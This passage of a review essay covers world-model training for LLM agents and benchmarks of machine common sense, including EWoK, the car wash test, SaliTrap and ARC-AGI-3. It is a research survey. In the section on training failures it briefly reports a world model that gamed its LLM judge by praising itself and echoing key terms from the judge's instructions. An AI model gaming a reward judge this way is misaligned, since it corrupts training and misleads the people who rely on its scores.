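Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, let the agent find out. At each situation in a demonstration, the agent proposes several actions other than the expert's, carries them out, and records what happens. It then learns to predict the results by minimizing

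L = −Σ log p(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over all recorded steps. An agent that is learning to book flights might enter an invalid date and learn to predict the error message. Afterwards, the same network learns to imitate the expert. The records of the agent's own actions can be up to ten times as large as the set of demonstrations.

In a second method, the model explains why the expert's action was better than its own alternatives, then learns from those explanations. Both methods beat plain imitation in all eight environments tested, and matched or exceeded it with half the demonstrations or fewer. In environments that give rewards, reinforcement learning also achieved better results when it started from these agents than from agents that had only imitated experts.

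Early experience reduces the need for experts and rewards, but it requires more real steps. With 1,000 demonstrated steps and five alternatives at each, the agent has to take 5,000 more. The environment also has to return to the expert's situation each time, which is easy in a text game but not in a live shop where one of the alternatives places an order.

The method can also work without demonstrations. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) uses it as a baseline, with the agent attempting each task four times and three steps from the best attempt serving as training examples. This avoids the cost of experts, but it probably leaves out many of the mistakes that made the original method informative.

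### Prediction as a warm-up

Li and colleagues tested a similar idea in *From Word to World*. They fine-tuned an agent to predict the environment's responses in 1,000 recorded episodes, then to imitate the actions in 1,000 episodes, and finally trained it with GRPO. This agent reached a higher success rate in both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld than one that skipped the prediction stage.

Li and colleagues write that the warm-up stabilizes reinforcement learning and reduces failures caused by wrong commonsense priors. Higher success rates alone don't establish either claim. The agent with the warm-up had also seen more text from the environment, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra training rather than from knowledge of the environment's dynamics.

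The Qwen Team tried a warm-up on a much larger scale. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with 35 billion parameters to predict single observations in the digital environments of *Qwen-AgentWorld*. During this training the model never called a tool or carried out a task. They then tested it as an agent on seven benchmarks, with no further training:

| Benchmark | Domain in the prediction training? | Before | After |
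|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Yes | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Yes | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Yes | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch | Yes | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval | No | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench | No | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 | No | 62.3 | 71.3 |

One task in Terminal-Bench shows how prediction can help. The agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting the list's address as unknown. Before the warm-up, the model wrongly predicted that correcting the delivery route would be enough, and it kept changing routes until time ran out. After the warm-up, it predicted that the server would check the recipient before looking at the route, so it added the address to the known recipients and completed the task. Across Terminal-Bench, among steps where the model's reasoning included an explicit prediction, the share of correct predictions rose from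 69.9% to 78.3%.

The seven gains are large, but training on prediction may not be the only way to get them. The warm-up started from an internal model that had received general fine-tuning but no world-model training. In the same paper, the ordinary Qwen3.5 model of the same size, also without world-model training, scored 65.4 on Claw-Eval and 47.9 on QwenClawBench. The warm-up brought the internal model to about the same level. A fairer test would compare the warm-up with an equal amount of reinforcement learning on some other reasoning task. The Qwen Team also measured the agent before any reinforcement learning on agent tasks, so the table contains no evidence about the stability of such training.

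### Predicting and acting together

An agent can also learn to predict the results of its actions while it learns to act. Reinforcement learning already produces the data for this, because every action leads to an observation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites a method called ECHO that uses these observations as additional training data and roughly doubles an agent's performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Lu and colleagues' version, PaW, minimizes

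L = L_RL + λ L_WM,

where L_RL is the usual loss for choosing actions and L_WM is a loss for predicting observations. Both update the same weights. The weight λ is 1 when every attempt in a group fails, and it shrinks as the average reward rises. PaW needs no additional steps in the environment and makes training about 2% slower.

The difficulty is that many observations contain details nobody could predict, such as the random code for each product in WebShop. The usual loss for a token, −log p, pushes the model with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. The push is 0.99 for a piece of a product code given a probability of 1%, and 0.8 for a word given 20%. PaW uses the loss 1 − p instead, which changes the push to p(1 − p), or about 0.01 for the piece of code and 0.16 for the word. PaW also ignores tokens that already have a probability above 20%.

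These choices matter a great deal. The table shows the success rates of a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| GRPO with PaW | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| PaW with the usual prediction loss | 68.5% | 57.2% |
| PaW with observations shuffled among actions | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| PaW with random words as observations | 69.8% | 60.8% |

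With the usual loss, learning to predict made the agent perform slightly worse than training with GRPO alone. The last two rows add a control that the warm-up experiments lacked. Shuffling keeps the environment's text but breaks the link between each action and its result. This removes most of the benefit, so the agent gained mainly from learning what its actions do and only a little from practice with the text.

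Lu and colleagues repeated each of their main experiments three times. The figures after ± give the spread between runs, in percentage points:

| Model and method | ALFWorld, without / with PaW | WebShop, without / with PaW |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 70.0 ± 4.2 / 77.9 ± 2.7 | 60.6 ± 4.6 / 68.6 ± 2.9 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GiGPO | 87.6 ± 1.6 / 90.4 ± 1.3 | 66.2 ± 3.4 / 75.3 ± 3.2 |
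| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 77.6 ± 5.2 / 80.6 ± 3.1 | 66.5 ± 3.6 / 70.5 ± 2.9 |
| 7 billion parameters, GiGPO | 90.8 ± 1.3 / 91.8 ± 1.2 | 73.8 ± 3.2 / 76.7 ± 2.7 |

GiGPO is a refinement of GRPO. The spread fell in all eight comparisons, but three runs are too few to measure it well. If PaW had no effect on the spread, a fall as large as the biggest one, from 5.2 to 3.1, would still happen by chance about one time in four. The consistent direction of the eight changes is better evidence, though several are tiny. Within ALFWorld, the spread increased on some kinds of task. PaW probably makes training somewhat more repeatable, but its effect on the average success rate is much clearer.

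The strongest evidence that prediction can rescue a failing run comes from Llama-3.2-3B in WebShop. With GRPO alone, the agent almost never got a reward and ended with a success rate of 4.0%. With PaW, it could learn from its failed attempts, began to succeed after some training, and reached 62.2%. Because the agent had never done well under GRPO alone, this result doesn't show that PaW would stop a successful policy from collapsing. Stronger models also have less to gain, and Qwen2.5-14B improved only from 74.7% to 77.1%.

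Another experiment in the paper comes close to testing for lost skills, although Lu and colleagues present it as a test of generalization. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model only in ALFWorld and then tested it in WebShop, where partly suitable purchases earn some points. The average WebShop score was 23.1 for the untrained model, 13.2 after training with GRPO and 44.8 with PaW, so GRPO training in ALFWorld apparently made the agent worse at shopping. The share of complete successes changed less, from 5.2% for the untrained model to 5.7% with GRPO and 10.8% with PaW. These results are promising, but they cover only one small model and one pair of environments, and the untrained model's score comes from a separate part of the paper.

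### Foresight in form only

A more direct approach is to have the agent write, before each action, what it expects to happen. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that an agent can learn to write such forecasts without learning to make accurate ones. They call this the format-capability gap.

The experiments used a model of 2 billion parameters that answered questions with a search engine. A language model made the training examples by looking at what happened later in a recorded attempt and summarizing it as a forecast, with an estimate of the chance of success. The agent learned to produce these forecasts, but they were often wrong or misleading. Its average score on seven sets of questions was 37.4, compared with 38.2 for an agent that had learned only to reason and act. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the forecasts brought no clear benefit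 at this stage. After reinforcement learning, the agent with forecasts was slightly ahead, at 47.0 compared with 46.1.

The researchers think fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, so the model has to acquire the knowledge earlier. They inserted similar forecasts into 200 billion tokens of agent records and trained the model on these records before fine-tuning. The agent that wrote forecasts then scored 41.8, compared with 39.9 for one that didn't.

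In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded forecasts that came true and estimates that matched the outcome. If the agent gives itself a probability q of success, it receives

I − (q − I)²,

where I is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that is 90% confident gets 0.99 for a success and −0.81 for a failure. Had it been only 20% confident of the attempt that failed, it would have lost just 0.04. This stage raised the average score to 50.6, compared with 49.1 for ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting point.

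The comparison also included the prediction method from *Agent Learning via Early Experience*. Starting from a model trained on the same agent records without forecasts, that method scored 40.2 after fine-tuning and 48.4 after reinforcement learning. Agents that learned to write forecasts from the same starting point scored lower at both stages. One likely reason is that the Early Experience method has a narrower target, the next observation, which can be checked against what the environment returned. A forecast summarizes a whole future attempt, so it depends on many later actions and can be plausible but empty.

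### Practising on simulated experience

In all these methods, the agent still acts in the real environment. *Position*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, argues that this is too expensive in fields such as robotics and experimental science, and that agents should learn from world models instead.

Li and colleagues compared real and simulated experience in *From Word to World*. An agent collected 1,000 successful episodes in the real environment and another 1,000 inside a fine-tuned world model, which also judged whether each simulated episode had succeeded. They avoided using GPT-4o as the agent because the world model had learned from GPT-4o's episodes and might have replayed them. They then trained new agents to imitate the collected episodes.

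In ScienceWorld, the agent trained on simulated episodes did as well as the one trained on real episodes, and the two were close in WebShop. An agent trained on all 2,000 episodes did better than either in ScienceWorld, but it had twice as much data.

The simulated episodes were good substitutes, but they did not reduce the total real experience used, because the world model had learned from tens of thousands of real episodes in each environment, far more than the 1,000 that the simulated ones replaced. Such a model saves real experience only if developers reuse it for many agents or can train it on existing records.

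In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on existing recordings of sessions, such as those available from the WebArena leaderboard. Another language model had added to each step an explanation of why the action led to its result. Their system, DreamGym, trains agents by reinforcement learning, with the fine-tuned model simulating the environment. When the agent acts, DreamGym looks up similar recorded steps, reasons about the effect of the action, and writes the next state and the reward. It describes a web page as a short list of its elements, without the underlying code.

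DreamGym also generates new tasks by creating harder variations of the ones where the agent's results are most mixed. This addresses the problem with GRPO, because the agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed.

According to Chen and colleagues, agents trained in DreamGym beat all the alternatives by more than 30% on WebArena, which isn't set up for reinforcement learning. In environments that are, agents trained only in DreamGym matched agents trained with GRPO or PPO in the real environment. Agents trained first in DreamGym and then in the real environment did more than 40% better than agents trained only in the real environment, and used less than a tenth of the real data.

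This is the best evidence that simulation can replace much of an agent's own experience. The world model still depends on real sessions, so the method is less useful for a website that no agent has visited. DreamGym also adds its own simulated steps to the records it looks up. This keeps the records relevant as the agent changes, but a wrong prediction could serve as an example for later ones. Chen and colleagues argue that an environment with varied experience and sensible consequences is enough for an agent, even if it isn't perfectly realistic.

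### Does the simulator need special training?

The Qwen Team compared an ordinary language model with a trained world model as simulators for OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that handle email, files, calendars and code. From a small number of real sessions, they created 4,000 simulated environments with different files, accounts and requests. An agent then practised in them, with up to 50 turns per task:

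| Simulator used for practice | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, an ordinary language model | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B, a trained world model | 69.7 | 55.0 |

With only general training, Qwen3.6-Plus imitated these environments well enough for agent training to continue, but not well enough to be a useful simulator. Qwen-AgentWorld-397B had seen no OpenClaw sessions in its world-model training, so any benefit from that training came from what it had learned about other environments. But the two simulators also differ in other ways. Comparing Qwen-AgentWorld-397B with the model it was built from would have isolated the effect of the training better. That original model had also predicted observations more accurately than Qwen3.6-Plus on AgentWorldBench.

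The trained world model wasn't always useful either. The team used it to simulate software tools and tested the resulting agents on two benchmarks that run real tools:

| Practice | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Simulation without control instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Simulation with control instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

The control instructions tell the simulator how to respond at each turn. They can make a tool fail occasionally, split a long answer over several pages, or hold back an intermediate result so that the agent has to ask again. They also specify the final state that counts as success. The Qwen Team attributes the poor results of uncontrolled simulation to the simulator making things up because it lacked information about the environment. The instructions supply some of that information and also make the practice harder, so it is unclear how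 much the added information and the added difficulty each contributed. The small drop on Tool Decathlon could well be due to chance.

### Beating a live search engine

For web search, the world model simulated a fictional internet. Each of 1,000 environments used a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented but consistent facts, such as a ranking of smartphones in 2029. Because the facts were invented, the agent could not answer from memory and had to search. It also had no reason to confuse them with real facts later.

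After practising in these worlds, the 35-billion-parameter agent improved from 34.0 to 50.3 on WideSearch, a test that requires collecting many facts from the real web. An agent that trained with a live search engine scored 45.6. The comparison covers the first 60 steps of training.

The simulated search engine was designed to teach agents to open pages, a useful habit on WideSearch, so this result doesn't mean that it was a better imitation of a search engine. The team told it to withhold full answers from the short extracts in its search results, so the agent had to open the pages. Agents trained in the simulation went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4.0. With the live search engine, the extracts often contained enough information, and the number fell to 1.5.

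The training questions presumably differed too, since a live search engine can't find facts about a fictional world. Isolating the effect of the simulation's quality would require using the same questions and withholding the same information from the live search results. The experiment is better evidence for another advantage of world models: developers can make practice deliberately unlike the real environment to teach a particular skill.

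The simulation still required real data, since Qwen-AgentWorld learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions. The Qwen Team emphasizes the variety and control that simulation offers, and doesn't present it as a way to cut costs.

### New ways for training to fail

Training a world model with reinforcement learning can itself be unstable. A recorded session of 20 steps can supply 20 prediction exercises, one for each observation, but each exercise contains everything in the one before it and a little more. When the Qwen Team used many exercises from the same session, training quickly collapsed. They compare this to the Echo Trap, in which the rewards stop varying and the policy degenerates. They solved the problem by using only one exercise from each session.

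The reward is another weak point because it usually depends on a judge. Besides the self-praise described earlier, the world model learned to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. The team also removed the model's reasoning before passing the answer to the judge, so that praise in the reasoning could not affect the score. A simulator that praises its own output would train agents poorly, since an agent might read that a failed action had succeeded.

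Simpler rewards worked less well. In one version, the judge picked whether the new prediction or one from an earlier stage of training was closer to the real observation. Learning was slow because the judge's choices became erratic when both predictions were plausible. In another version, the judge had to guess whether an observation came from the real environment. Training barely made progress, partly because a perfect prediction is identical to the real observation, so the judge can't tell them apart.

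## How much of this is common sense rather than recall?

Training a language model on records from an environment can make up for missing common sense, but only in similar environments. In other environments, an agent depends on the model's existing knowledge. Researchers disagree about whether that knowledge amounts to common sense, partly because they define the term differently. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) lists how to define common sense and how to test for it among the field's open questions.

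Common sense can mean a store of facts that nearly everyone knows, such as that water runs through holes. One can test for it by asking about those facts. A model that has read them often enough will answer correctly from memory, so under this definition common sense and recall are the same thing.

Common sense can also mean reliably using such facts when nobody has asked about them. Suppose a cook wants to carry soup to the table in a colander and asks for the shortest route. A helper with common sense will point out that the soup will drain through the holes. A test of this ability has to leave the relevant fact unstated and vary the wording, because a model may recall the fact in one context and fail to use it in another.

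Under the strictest definition, common sense is the ability to cope with a situation that nobody has ever described. For example, a person playing a game in which liquids flow upwards will soon start turning cups upside down. To test a language model for this ability, researchers have to invent the rules, so that the model can't rely on recall.

An agent working in an ordinary kitchen or a familiar web shop mostly needs to apply known facts reliably, but one exploring unfamiliar software or games also needs the strictest kind of common sense.

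### The tests that models passed

Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schema in 2011 as a test of machine common sense. Each schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase instead of the trophy. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader has to know something about fitting objects into containers. By 2019, fine-tuned language models got about 90% of these sentences right, close to what people score.

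Larger tests followed that year. WinoGrande has about 44,000 problems of the same kind. In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short passage. PIQA covers everyday actions, such as the better way to cut a piece of glass. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) describes it as a test of practical reasoning and of what objects are made of and used for. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, where people score about 95.6%, and 87.5% on WinoGrande, where people score 94%. According to *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), leading models now score close to people on most such tests.

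Critics doubted early on that these scores measured common sense. *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* (2022) cites evidence that models did well partly by using statistical patterns in the questions that were unrelated to their meaning. For example, a language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, so a model might learn to recognize machine-written text without understanding the passage. HellaSwag's designers kept only wrong endings that fooled the models of 2019, which does little to stop later models from using this shortcut.

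Some questions also have little to do with common sense. In *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, Do, Li and colleagues (2024) checked two popular question sets, CommonsenseQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0, against a definition compiled from earlier ones. A large share of the questions required other kinds of knowledge, and language models did worse on those that required common sense. The overall scores therefore overstated the models' common sense.

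Published answers can also end up in the training data. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an example from the earlier ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the model receives coloured grids as numbers. In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had not given the colours. The model had evidently seen a lot of material about these puzzles.

### Ice in the oven

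*Elements of World Knowledge*, or EWoK, reduces the influence of shortcuts by comparing sentences that differ in very little. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) covers basic physical, spatial and social knowledge. Each item has two contexts and two target sentences, and each target is plausible after only one of the contexts. An item of this type might look like this:

| Context | "It melts." | "It stays frozen." |
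|---|---|---|
| The ice is in the oven. | plausible | implausible |
| The ice is in the freezer. | implausible | plausible |

The model should give "It melts" a higher probability after the first context than after the second, and the reverse for "It stays frozen":

P(melts | oven) > P(melts | freezer) and P(frozen | freezer) > P(frozen | oven).

Both sides of each comparison use the same target sentence, so it doesn't matter if "It melts" is more common in general. The model must respond to the word that changed. None of the 20 open-weight models tested in 2024 did as well as people.

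A failure on such an item is good evidence that the model doesn't connect the context with its consequence when it assigns probabilities. The same model may still answer correctly when asked where ice melts, because the question directs it to the relevant fact. Odd sentences can also lower both probabilities for reasons that have little to do with physics. And a model can pass the ice example by associating "oven" with "melts", so minimal pairs limit shortcuts but don't rule them out. Minimal pairs mostly test whether a model has the right facts and makes short inferences from them.

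### Walking to the car wash

Some of the best-known failures involve questions a child could answer. For example, when a user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive, many models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there.

Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* also put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% correctly said "drive". They did better than 48 of the 53 models. GPT-5 answered correctly in seven attempts out of ten, about as reliably as the people. Some of the people who got it wrong were probably clicking through without much thought, but the result still suggests that not everyone finds the question trivial.

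Some newer models still get the car wash question wrong. In a later poll of 35 models, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 answered "walk", including GPT-5.4 Mini, and 12 answered "drive". Claude Opus 4.8 correctly chose driving in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, though that was a single response. The question was famous by then, so a correct answer may come from recall rather than common sense.

Two larger tests use questions of this kind. Tang's *BrainBench* has 100, including whether to walk or sail to a dock where a boat needs repairs, and whether to search online for help when the internet is down. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 impossible requests that come with plenty of numbers to calculate with. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon, using a lighter 50 metres under water, and buying umbrellas today to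 prevent yesterday's rain. To pass, a model has to point out the problem without then supplying a plan.

| Model | BrainBench | SaliTrap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 54.8% |

The same models score about 30 points lower on SaliTrap, largely because of how the researchers chose its questions. They tried each draft on a strong model, and if the model saw the problem, they disguised it further. Wu, Xue and colleagues say that SaliTrap is meant to expose weaknesses, so its scores don't measure how often a model makes such mistakes in ordinary use. Neither test has a formal human baseline, and a search this thorough would find questions that fool people too. For example, many people say two when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the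 ark, although they know it was Noah.

### Knowing it and using it

There is good evidence that models often have the knowledge these questions require. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times in each of six ways:

| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0% |
| With a role for the model to play | 0% |
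| With details of the car and where it was parked | 30% |
| With instructions to set out the situation and the task first | 85% |
| With those instructions and the details | 95% |
| With all of these | 100% |

Making the model write out the goal, which was to get the car washed, helped much more than telling it where the car was. None of the successful prompts explained how car washes work, so that information must already have been in the model.

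The evidence from SaliTrap is more mixed. GLM-5.1 mentioned the problem with the request but went along with it in 44% of cases, and properly refused in only 27%. When Wu, Xue and colleagues took cases like these from four models and asked only about the underlying fact, all four models answered more than 90% correctly. They conclude that the misleading request suppresses knowledge the models have.

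However, this follow-up covered only cases in which the model had already noticed the problem, so the model was likely to do well. Knowledge might be missing in the cases it left out, where the model never mentioned anything wrong. Another experiment provides a better argument, because telling two models to check whether the task was feasible substantially raised their scores on the whole benchmark.

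Extended thinking raised the BrainBench scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by only about three points each, which suggests that limited reasoning time explains few of their errors. Reasoning helped GPT-5.6 Sol far more in the earlier tests on running programs. The reason may be that a question about a variable's value makes clear what to calculate, while a model that misreads the car wash question as one about distance can spend its extra time comparing walking speeds. GPT-5.4 scored 27 points lower with extended thinking on questions that test for mistakes in simple physics, but there are only five questions in that category.

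Answers also vary from one attempt to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking was right 80.3% of the time, but only 74% of the questions got a correct answer on every run. An agent that meets the same situation every day would sometimes handle it correctly and sometimes not, and that unreliability matters more than whether the model's weights contain the knowledge.

### One rule changed

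Researchers can separate inference from recall by changing one rule of a familiar task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this with 11 tasks. One was addition in base nine, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. In base nine, 15 + 26 is 42 instead of 41, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over. GPT-4 solved some problems under the changed rules but consistently did worse than on the usual versions.

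This shows that GPT-4's skill at addition depended partly on the familiar form. It doesn't show that GPT-4 was only reciting, since recitation would have solved the changed problems only by luck. Most people would also be slower and less accurate in base nine because they haven't practiced it.

A failure is stronger evidence of recall when the changed rule makes the task no harder. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained by reinforcement learning. One problem required adding and subtracting before multiplying, so that 2 + 3 × 4 would be 20 instead of 14. A model given this problem still calculated in the usual order. On problems with such changed rules, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

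*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) describes a useful variation on the method that keeps the task the same but uses rarer inputs or a less common format. Because no rule has changed, a model's failure on this version can't come from a conflict with a memorized rule and is more likely due to unfamiliarity.

Agents often encounter changed rules. For example, "delete" may remove a file permanently on one website but archive it on another. A strong prior makes the usual meaning hard to set aside, as in the altered versions of Crafter. But these results come from GPT-4 and models with a few billion parameters, which are far weaker than today's best models, so they are better evidence that the risk exists than of its current size.

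### Learning a world by playing with it

In a changed-rule test, the model is told the new rule. AutumnBench, which Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, introduced, makes it find the rules out. It consists of 43 small grid worlds, some of which resemble growing plants or building sandcastles. The player first explores a world for as long as it likes, with no goal and no reward, and can reset it at any time. It then faces one of three tasks:

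- Prediction: the player sees a sequence with parts hidden and picks the missing content of the last frame from six options.
- Change detection: the player acts in a version of the world in which one rule changes partway through, and has to report when.
- Planning: the player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

These tasks test more than next-step prediction. The player needs firm expectations about what should have happened to notice that a rule has changed. This is close to the surprise that Sutton considers essential.

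Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. People did better in every world and on every type of task. About an eighth of people's distinct actions were resets, and another eighth were steps on which they only watched. Resets and watching together made up less than 7% of each model's distinct actions, and Claude never reset the world in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as one would to check whether the same actions lead to the same result. The models often kept using a rule they had inferred earlier, even after identifying evidence against it.

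However, the human score is higher than a typical person's. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the researchers counted the 80th-percentile result as "human" to allow for participants who made little effort. On a pass-or-fail task, five successes in 20 attempts are enough for a perfect human score. Each model had only one attempt, so a model that succeeded a quarter of the time would average 0.25 on such a task, while people with the same success rate could get 1.

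Presentation may also explain some of the gap, since people saw a moving picture while the models read each grid as rows of colour names. The models' scores also changed with the wording of the prompt, though people stayed well ahead with every version tried. More computation helped in only some worlds. In 18 of the 43, scores did not rise steadily from the cheapest model to the most expensive. The results are good evidence that the reasoning models of mid-2025 were poor experimenters, but much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which have done very well on a similar test.

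### From half a percent to a hundred

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions on which the Schema agent succeeded, deliberately leaves out everyday knowledge, so what a model has read about kitchens does not help it. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the games avoid words, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". Players need to understand only objects, simple geometry, basic physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some things pursue goals.

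An agent's score on each level is the ratio of the number of actions people needed to the number the agent needed, squared. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total. An agent that completes only that level, with three times as many actions as people, scores 0.7%. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, which suggests that models rarely got far beyond the opening levels.

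The table gives results on games kept private by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. The first row comes from the *ARC-AGI-3* paper and the second from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The other rows give the latest scores in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | With reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
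| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | not reported |

In the standard setup, a model carries only its written notes from one move to the next. The provider adapter also keeps the model's reasoning from earlier moves and condenses it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown the effect of keeping this reasoning with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was kept.

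Critics have argued that the high scores reflect the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and manages its memory, more than the model itself. Constantin (2026), for example, is headlined *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. But this harness contains no advice about the games. It lets the model remember its earlier reasoning, as people can when they play. The score with memory is therefore a fairer measure of whether a model can work out unfamiliar rules. The lower score measures how well a model works when it keeps losing its earlier reasoning, which also matters for some agents.

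"Humans can solve 100%" means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, though six or more did in many games. Not every player could complete every game. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, so it had caught up with people by this measure.

### What had been missing?

The two setups show that memory was one of the things holding models back before their scores rose from 0.5% to nearly 100% in about six months. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that perception was not one of them. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers had designed for such games. The model received the grid in the same form both times, so it could evidently make out what was on it. But in another game it scored 0% with or without the software, so the evidence doesn't rule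 out perception problems in other games.

*DiG-bench* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It recreated the logic of five of the public games in short strings of text. In these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the private games in March. The text versions could not copy the originals exactly because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, and the public games are easier than the private ones. Still, a good part of the early difficulty seems to have come from seeing and reasoning about space rather than from discovering rules.

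Pre-training doesn't explain the success by itself. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that language models without training in step-by-step reasoning still did poorly in March 2026 even on the first ARC test, from 2019, so the ability to handle unfamiliar rules apparently also depends on that training. Practice on similar puzzles may have helped too. The private games differ from the public ones, but a developer could generate thousands of games in the same style. A model trained on those would learn to work out the rules of grid games, a real skill that might not extend to a factory or a hospital ward.

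The ability is no longer limited to the largest commercial models. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent built on an open model and run on one graphics card without internet access. The agent scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It had no training on the test games and learned each game's rules only by testing guesses and writing the results to files.

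### Errors that no person would make

Optimists can point to broad progress. GPT-5.4 scored 31 points higher than GPT-4o on BrainBench. The strictest kind of test, with rules nobody has described, went from nearly impossible to nearly solved within a year. Many of the remaining failures disappear when a prompt makes the model consider its goal, which suggests that they come more from bad habit than from lack of knowledge. People are also a lower standard than critics assume, if more than a quarter of them would walk to the car wash.

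The sceptics also have a good case, because language models make mistakes that a person wouldn't. A model can say that a slotted spoon won't hold water and then work out how many trips it will take to carry water with one. Models that do this can also write working software, so their mistakes don't come from a general lack of intelligence. It is safe to assume that a person who solves hard problems will also manage easy ones, but that assumption fails for language models in places that are hard to predict. Developers can train away each published example, but researchers who look for new ones keep finding them.

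Both descriptions can be true, because they refer to different meanings of common sense. The models mostly know the facts, and the best ones can also work out new rules when they know that this is their task. But they don't reliably notice, unprompted, that an ordinary fact is relevant. It is surprising that they find this harder than learning an unfamiliar world. The difference is that in a game without instructions, a model can easily tell that there is something to find out, and it sees at once when a guess is wrong. The car wash question provides no such cue or feedback.

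Even when models succeed, they may not do it the way people do. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3 and compared them with several agents. Half of the successful human attempts included qualitative descriptions of how things worked, versus 14.3% of the successful attempts by three of the agent systems, including Schema. GPT-6 Astra, according to ARC Prize, turned each game into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them, and it played no worse for doing so.

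### Right often enough

An agent's predictions don't have to be human-like in order to be useful. What matters is how often they are wrong in the situations the agent meets, and what the errors cost:

expected loss per action = Σ P(situation) × P(wrong prediction | situation) × cost of the error.

Suppose one household robot makes a wrong prediction 5% of the time, but only about which cupboard holds the plates, and each error wastes a minute. It loses an average of three seconds per action. A second robot is wrong only 0.1% of the time, but each error ruins an appliance that takes ten hours' wages to replace. It loses the equivalent of 36 seconds per action, 12 times as much as the first, yet a commonsense benchmark would rank it far higher.

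The formula also shows why tests like SaliTrap are hard to interpret for agents. They estimate the chance of a wrong prediction in situations that researchers selected because models fail there, but they don't measure how common those situations are. An agent can also recover from some errors, so the more serious ones are those that can't be undone or that go unnoticed. For example, an agent that walks to the car wash without the car will notice the mistake on arrival and can walk 100 metres back to get it.

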